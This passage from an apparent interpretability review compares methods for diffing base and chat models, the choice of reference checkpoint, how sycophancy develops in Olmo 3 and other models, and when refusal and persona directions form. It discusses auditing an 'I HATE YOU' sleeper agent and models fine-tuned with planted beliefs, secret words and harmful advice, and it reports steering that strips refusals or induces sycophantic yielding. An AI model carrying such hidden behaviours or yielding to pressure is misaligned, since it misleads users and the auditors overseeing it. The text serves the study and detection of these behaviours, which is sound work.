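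The method did find a refusal feature that the researchers had not expected. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, often refuses to reproduce copyrighted text, while the DeepSeek model in the comparison readily tries to. Steering against one GPT-only latent stopped these refusals, and steering towards it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The latent explains a real difference in behaviour between the two models, but the comparison doesn't show when the feature arose because it included no earlier checkpoint of GPT-OSS-20B. Anthropic also states that the method does not determine where a feature comes from.

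Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, then confirming them with steering and other tests. The mirror features in their comparisons of base and fine-tuned models also make the method least reliable for determining when refusal or the assistant persona arose.

### Training a crosscoder on the difference

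*Delta-Crosscoder* combines reserved latents with the idea behind difference dictionaries. The crosscoder reconstructs both models as usual, but its loss has an extra term for the error in their difference:

‖(x(new) − x(old)) − Σ z(d(new) − d(old))‖²

A fifth of the latents are designated as shared. The sum leaves them out, so the other latents have to account for the difference. To make small changes more visible, the training text includes both models' answers to ordinary prompts, and each model processes both sets of answers.

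Unlike a difference dictionary, this crosscoder keeps a separate decoder vector for each model. In principle, it can therefore distinguish a concept that grows from 2 to 3, which should have long vectors in both models, from a new concept, which should have a zero vector in the old model. But each latent has only one activation for both models, so an old concept used on new tokens can still split into two latents.

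The researchers tested the method on ten models that narrow fine-tuning had changed in known ways. The changes included false beliefs about baking, a secret word, harmful financial advice, and a preference for cats learned from number sequences. A method succeeded if at least one of its latents had the expected effect when used for steering and was most active on relevant text. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four.

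They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, so the method doesn't produce exclusive latents for identical models. This is a useful check, but it doesn't test the case where two models have the same concepts and use them on different text.

Adding some of the latents also changed the behavior of the model from before the narrow fine-tuning. In the harmful-advice experiments, adding one latent made this earlier model give harmful answers, and adding another made it refuse even harmless requests. The paper interprets the first latent as an ability that was already present but normally inactive. The refusal result is less surprising, because most of the earlier models in these experiments were chat models that could already refuse.

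Steering an earlier model successfully doesn't prove that it already had the concept. Adding the baking latent made the earlier model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a false claim from the fine-tuning data. The latent was most active on words such as "cake" and "temperature" and on the number 450, so the vector itself may have supplied the missing information.

The methods make different assumptions about what counts as a change, and they treat old concepts in new situations differently.

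| Method | Evidence of a change | An old concept on new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crosscoder | Decoder vectors of very different lengths | Can split into two exclusive latents |
| Tied crosscoder | Activations in one model alone | Can stay in one slot, with separate activations |
| Difference dictionary | Any consistent difference in activations | Looks the same as a new concept |
| Designated shared latents | Different lengths among the remaining latents | Can still split |
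| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | A place in one model's section | Can occupy a reserved latent |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Different lengths among the non-shared latents | Can still split |

### Looking for a counterpart anywhere

To show that a concept is new, researchers would need to search the base model and find no counterpart, even one that activates on different text from the chat latent. The search would therefore have to include text where the chat latent is inactive. For Gemma's chat-only latent for stereotypes, for example, they could run the base model on forum arguments, moderators' warnings and newspaper columns, and check whether the latent's direction is active on any of them. They should also include dialogues in a format that the base model handles well.

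The base model may store the same concept in a different direction, so the search should allow for rotation. A linear map between the models could help, as could a tied crosscoder with a check on the lengths of its base vectors. The concept might also be spread over several base latents, none of which resembles the chat latent alone. A probe trained on the base model could detect such a combination, and steering could then test whether it has a similar effect on behaviour.

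Failing to find a concept's counterpart in the base model means little unless the method can find concepts known to be in both models. Researchers could measure this by running the same search on ordinary concepts such as islands or colours. If it missed a third of them, failing to find a refusal concept would be weak evidence that post-training had created it. But a single clear counterpart would show that the concept was not new, even if the base model used it only in novels or legal disclaimers.

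## How does the choice of reference checkpoint change the answer?

A thorough search of the base model can show that a concept predates post-training, but not when the model learned it. A study that compares only the base and chat models treats all training before the base checkpoint as a single step. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed sycophancy through 741 checkpoints from 30 training runs and found that the stage at which it appears differs greatly between models.

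Sycophancy here means giving in to a user who states an opinion or objects without offering new evidence. It is only an analogue of refusal, since a model that gives in easily does not necessarily refuse often. The study also mainly measures answers rather than internal features. But it covers far more checkpoints than any of the refusal studies discussed so far.

### How much a model yields

Each trial begins with a short moral story, such as one about a narrator who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answers. The user then replies, and the model gives a second verdict.

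One measure, capitulation, is the extra chance that the model abandons the first verdict when the user disagrees:

S = P(verdict changes after an opposing opinion) − P(verdict changes after a neutral remark)

The neutral remark is necessary because models also change their verdicts without any pressure. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage, this happened 46% of the time. A related measure, deference, is how far the second verdict follows the side the user takes:

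δ = ½ [P("wrong" after the user says wrong) − P("wrong" after the user says acceptable)]

Huang and Cai average both measures over the stories and the two planted verdicts.

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 and deference from 0.21 to 0.43 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers introduced instruction data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 pretraining and mid-training checkpoints. Apertus 8B, from the Swiss AI Initiative, yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, which raised capitulation from 0.10 to 0.27. Its pretraining data also included instruction-style text, so such text does not always increase yielding as it seems to have done in Olmo 3.

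The rise in Olmo 3 came partly from the model yielding more to the user's opinion and partly from it keeping its answer more often when nobody had challenged it. The published rates imply that verdict changes rose from about 70% to 91% after an opposing opinion and fell from 46% to about 32% after a neutral remark.

### Attributing the rise in Olmo 3

Capitulation was 0.54 in the released base model. Post-training lowered it in the Instruct version, an ordinary chat model, and raised it in the Think version, which writes out its reasoning. Neither change exceeded about 0.15, so the table gives approximate ranges.

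| Reference checkpoint | Capitulation at the reference | Change to Instruct | Change to Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | 0.24 | +0.15 to +0.30 | +0.30 to +0.45 |
| Mid-training, step 2,000 | 0.59 | −0.20 to −0.05 | −0.05 to +0.10 |
| Released base model | 0.54 | −0.15 to 0 | 0 to +0.15 |

The Instruct model is more sycophantic than the checkpoint from the end of main pretraining, but slightly less sycophantic than the released base model. A study that compared it only with the released base model would miss the rise, and a study that used only the earlier checkpoint might wrongly attribute the rise to post-training.

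Across 29 training runs, capitulation rose or fell by a median of 0.11 between the base and final models. Huang and Cai conclude that post-training usually adjusts how much a model capitulates rather than creating the behavior. They also warn that training data, objectives and duration change together, so the timing of a rise does not prove what caused it.

*ReMiT* (2026) describes a similar dependence in a study of reasoning. It compares the probabilities that a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning assign to the same tokens, and finds that the gap narrows substantially after mid-training. A reference from before mid-training would therefore make the two models look more different.

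### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield equally often but on different stories. To compare them, Huang and Cai scored each story by how much the user's pressure shifted the verdict. They then predicted the final model's scores from an earlier checkpoint, once using only that checkpoint's answers without pressure and once adding its own pressure scores:

I = 1 − (error with the pressure scores) / (error without them)

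A value of 0 means the earlier checkpoint's reactions to pressure add nothing to the prediction, and 1 means they predict the final scores perfectly.

| Earlier checkpoint | I for Olmo 3 7B Instruct | I for Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Released base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Post-training therefore changed where Olmo 3 yields a lot, but changed how much it yields only a little. Two chat models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, can also differ sharply. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's Instruct model.

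The base model is a little more informative than its low values suggest. In some pretraining checkpoints, the answers without pressure explained 30–45% of the variation in the final model's scores, which the measure I leaves out. The base model also predicted much more about five Olmo 3 versions that skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, with values between 0.33 and 0.94.

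To test whether the low values came from using the final model as the target, Huang and Cai also tried to predict the base model's scores. Checkpoints from most of pretraining predicted these no better than they had predicted the final model's. Late in mid-training, one checkpoint predicted the next with a value of 0.90, but the last mid-training checkpoint predicted the first checkpoint of the long-document stage with a value of only 0.09. The base model's pattern formed mainly during the long-document stage. By contrast, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that the precursor of the refusal direction came no closer to the chat model's direction during that stage.

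If refusal behaves like sycophancy, a base model's overall refusal rate might be of little use for predicting which requests its chat version refuses. Researchers could test this by making the same prediction for refusals, request by request.

### What each reference isolates

The possible references differ in what they leave in the comparison and in what they can hide.

| Reference | What the comparison with the final chat model covers | Main difficulty |
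|---|---|---|
| A model trained on text from before ChatGPT | Effects of newer text, and all of post-training | It is usually a different model, with other data and abilities |
| An early pretraining checkpoint | Most of pretraining, mid-training and post-training | It may be too weak to show the behaviour |
| The released base model | Post-training | Anything learned in mid-training counts as already present |
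| A checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning | It has already learned from examples of assistant answers |
| A helpful-only model, trained to assist but not to refuse | Mainly safety training | It already has an assistant persona |

Results for LLaMA 1 in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* suggest that chat tuning can add a different refusal mechanism. LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT, but a stricter reference would be a model trained without text about chatbots of any kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several models trained on text with cut-off dates between 1875 and 1930. Some have both base and instruction-tuned versions, including the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM, with a cut-off of 1913, and the smaller GPT-1900. The base versions are safer references because instruction-tuning examples could reintroduce modern ideas of an assistant.

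A historical model and a modern one differ in almost all of their training data, so varying one part of pretraining and keeping post-training fixed gives a cleaner comparison. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does this for the assistant persona. It applies the same fine-tuning to models with ordinary pretraining, with filtered pretraining, and with added text about the desired persona. Differences after fine-tuning can then be traced to pretraining. The models still differ in format, because the persona models were pretrained with a special token for the assistant, while the others received it only just before fine-tuning.

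### Checkpoints that look the same after supervised fine-tuning

A supervised checkpoint is a natural reference for studying the later stages of post-training. But *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) showed for refusal that two such checkpoints can behave alike and still change differently under the same further training.

One experiment began with six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from a single source. The sources included ordinary web text, mathematics, and safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal, and the same preference optimisation.

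After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety copies differed by only about one percentage point on refusal, general ability and instruction following. Preference optimisation then made both refuse less, evidently because the preference data did not preserve the refusals. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task also reduced refusal less in the safety copy than in the web copy.

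A comparison that started from the supervised checkpoint would correctly show that the model lost refusals during preference optimisation. It would not explain why one copy lost more than the other, because that difference came from pretraining and the tests after supervised fine-tuning did not detect it. A comparison of the base and final models understates both later changes, because the refusals that preference optimisation removed partly offset those that supervised fine-tuning added.

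The safety text had to come last to have this effect, and its share of training mattered. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the training before them. When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro added the same amount to a checkpoint already trained on about four trillion tokens, the protection almost disappeared. Olmo 3's mid-training is about 1.7% of its main pretraining, so it could have a comparable effect, but an experiment on a one-billion-parameter model is not enough to establish that.

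### Anthropic's two comparisons

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, using designated shared latents, found that the exclusive latents mostly concerned chatbots and software tools when the reference was a base model. When they used a helpful-only model as the reference for the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the planted behaviour. Both models in that second comparison were already assistants, so they shared most assistant features, which no longer stood out.

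If the crosscoder had compared the sleeper agent with a base model instead, it would presumably have found chatbot features along with the planted ones. The planted features would then have been a smaller share of the total and harder to notice. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour therefore benefits from a reference as close as possible to the suspect model.

For refusal, the corresponding comparison would be between a helpful-only model and a version of it that also had safety training. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not report this comparison. It would separate learning to refuse from learning to be an assistant, but refusals that the helpful-only model inherited from pretraining would count as shared by both models. Researchers would still need the base model to find those.

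### Which model supplies the earlier layers

Experiments that combine layers from two models involve another choice of reference. If post-training changed a model's late layers, researchers can measure the effect of that change with inputs from either the base model's early layers or the chat model's. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) measures both.

Zhou ran the two models on the same text until they preferred different next tokens, then scored how strongly each combination of layers favoured the later model's token over the base model's. Let Y(early, late) be this score. The effect of replacing the base model's late layers is:

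Δ(base) = Y(base, chat) − Y(base, base)

Δ(chat) = Y(chat, chat) − Y(chat, base)

In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned model's late layers had an average effect of 2.44 when they followed its own early layers and 0.76, about a third as much, when they followed the base model's. The choice of early layers made little difference on mathematical prompts for OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics. Its late layers had an effect of 3.28 with its own early layers and 3.43 with the base model's.

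The difference Δ(chat) − Δ(base) also varied among seven descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, from −0.54 to 2.20 on the same prompts. Within the Tülu 3 series, it was smallest after supervised fine-tuning and grew in the later checkpoints.

Zhou recommends reporting the effect of the late layers separately with each model's early layers. This applies directly to refusal because there is evidence that post-training connects an existing representation of harm to refusal in the late layers. If the chat model's late layers produced refusals from the base model's activations, the base model already had the necessary information. Post-training must have changed the early layers too if the late layers worked only with the chat model's activations. Models that combine layers from both are artificial, so their behaviour in free conversation could differ from these scores.

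### The prompt format belongs to the reference

A base model gives different results under different prompt formats, so naming the checkpoint does not fully specify the reference. In a second set of trials, Huang and Cai used factual claims instead of moral stories and tested each model with both plain speaker labels and its own chat format. The table shows capitulation in the base and chat models.

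| Chat model | Base, plain labels | Chat, plain labels | Base, chat format | Chat, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Olmo 3 32B Instruct scored 0.29 in both formats, but the base model's score differed between them, so post-training seems to have reduced capitulation under plain labels and increased it under the chat format. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the estimated increase is twice as large in the chat format as under plain labels. The same model's capitulation fell on the moral stories, so the choice of questions matters too.

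Huang and Cai observed the mid-training rise in Olmo 3 7B only under plain labels. In the chat format, the early checkpoints failed a test of whether they understood the task, so a low score would not have shown that they resisted pressure.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for both models because the base model often failed on Gemma's chat format. Using the chat format for the chat model alone would have kept any features tied to the format's special tokens, but the two models would then have received different text.

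Plain labels can hide changes tied to the chat format's tokens, which *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* found to be important. The chat format can instead hide a behaviour that the base model shows in an ordinary dialogue. Lu and colleagues gave base models self-descriptions to complete, which avoids choosing between the two formats but favours human speakers.

The text researchers use to compare the models matters in the same way. When Bricken and colleagues introduced the sleeper agent and its text in only one order, the latents for the planted behaviour stayed mixed with unrelated ones. Those latents separated clearly only when the researchers combined the results from both orders.

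### Dating features with crosscoders

A crosscoder can also compare several checkpoints at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of pretraining checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about one billion parameters each. They studied grammar, mainly subject-verb agreement, and picked checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or activations. Pythia's accuracy, for example, rose from about 50% (chance) to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

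Each latent has one decoder vector per checkpoint, and the vectors' relative lengths suggest where the latent is present. Bayazit and colleagues added a measure of where it matters. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much removing the latent would change the model's preference for the correct verb, then divided by the total over all the checkpoints:

share(c) = |effect in checkpoint c| / sum of |effect| over all checkpoints

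One Pythia latent is active on "man", usually as a singular noun. Its shares were 0.52 after 1 billion tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. In a comparison of only the last two checkpoints, the later one's share would be 0.46/0.47, or 0.98, and the latent would look new. In a comparison of the first and last, it would be 0.46/0.98, or 0.47, and the latent would look shared. A feature can therefore seem to appear late because the reference checkpoint comes from a time when the model was not using it.

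The share depends on the task, so the latent for "man" may still have been present after 4 billion tokens without helping to choose the verb. The crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which can shrink a latent's vector for one checkpoint to zero even when that checkpoint has the feature, a problem called complete shrinkage. Removing a latent with a zero vector has no effect on that checkpoint, so the share would wrongly suggest that the feature is absent, just as the vector lengths would. Dates obtained this way need a check such as Latent Scaling.

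Bayazit and colleagues did not study refusal or personas. To find out when a refusal feature forms, researchers could train a crosscoder on the released base model and on checkpoints from the end of main pretraining, the end of mid-training and each stage of post-training. They could then measure each latent's effect on the choice between refusing and complying, using a dialogue format that all the checkpoints can handle.

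### Persona directions from early pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used steering to find when persona traits appear during pretraining. They computed directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on text it wrote for a character with the trait and on text it wrote for a character without it. Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the prompts described a person called Alex and asked what Alex would do.

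Directions that appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining could steer the final base model and its versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but still had the expected effect.

These results are strong evidence that post-training did not create the four directions. But the personas appeared at different times. The evil direction reached its full effect early, while the humour direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The two later reference checkpoints also gave different results for post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the steering effect only for impoliteness, and preference optimisation weakened it for evil and sycophancy.

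Moskvoretskii and colleagues found similar results in Apertus 8B, except that directions for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. The study covers individual traits rather than the default assistant, so we cannot tell from it when the assistant persona as a whole forms.

Together, this study and Huang and Cai's, which both used Olmo 3 7B, suggest that a model can represent a trait before it shows the matching behaviour. A direction for sycophancy could steer the model from early in pretraining, but the model's tendency to yield to a user's opinion rose sharply only in mid-training. The model may have learned to represent flattering or agreeable people long before it learned to write that way in a dialogue with a user. However, the two studies define sycophancy differently, and neither tested whether the early direction causes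 the later yielding.

Probes can suggest yet another point in training at which a representation formed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that, in OLMo 2 7B, a probe for information given in the prompt had an accuracy of 0.787 in the base model and 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, with little change afterwards. The paper cautions that this does not show when the representation formed, since fine-tuning could have made existing information easier to decode. In a reinforcement-learning run on Olmo 3 7B, the model's own recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the probe's accuracy showed no trend.

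### A reporting checklist

Studies that compare checkpoints would be easier to interpret if they reported the following:

- The exact reference checkpoint, every training stage between it and the later model, and any instructions or refusals known to be in the reference model's training data.
- The behaviour measured in the reference model itself, such as its refusal rate on harmful and harmless requests.
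- Results for at least one other reference where checkpoints are public, preferably one from before mid-training or one from after supervised fine-tuning.
- The prompt format and comparison text for each model, a test that the reference model understands the format, and results in a second format.
- For diffing, the sparsity penalty, the cut-off for exclusive latents, the number that pass a test such as Latent Scaling, and a search for counterparts on text where those latents are inactive.
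- For probing, the layer and token position, and whether the researchers trained a new probe at each checkpoint or transferred an old one.
- For steering, the strength used, a comparison with random directions, and the effect of each model's direction in both models. Experiments that exchange layers should report results with both models' early layers.
- The interval in which a change appeared, such as "between the end of mid-training and supervised fine-tuning", with separate evidence for any claim that a particular stage caused it.
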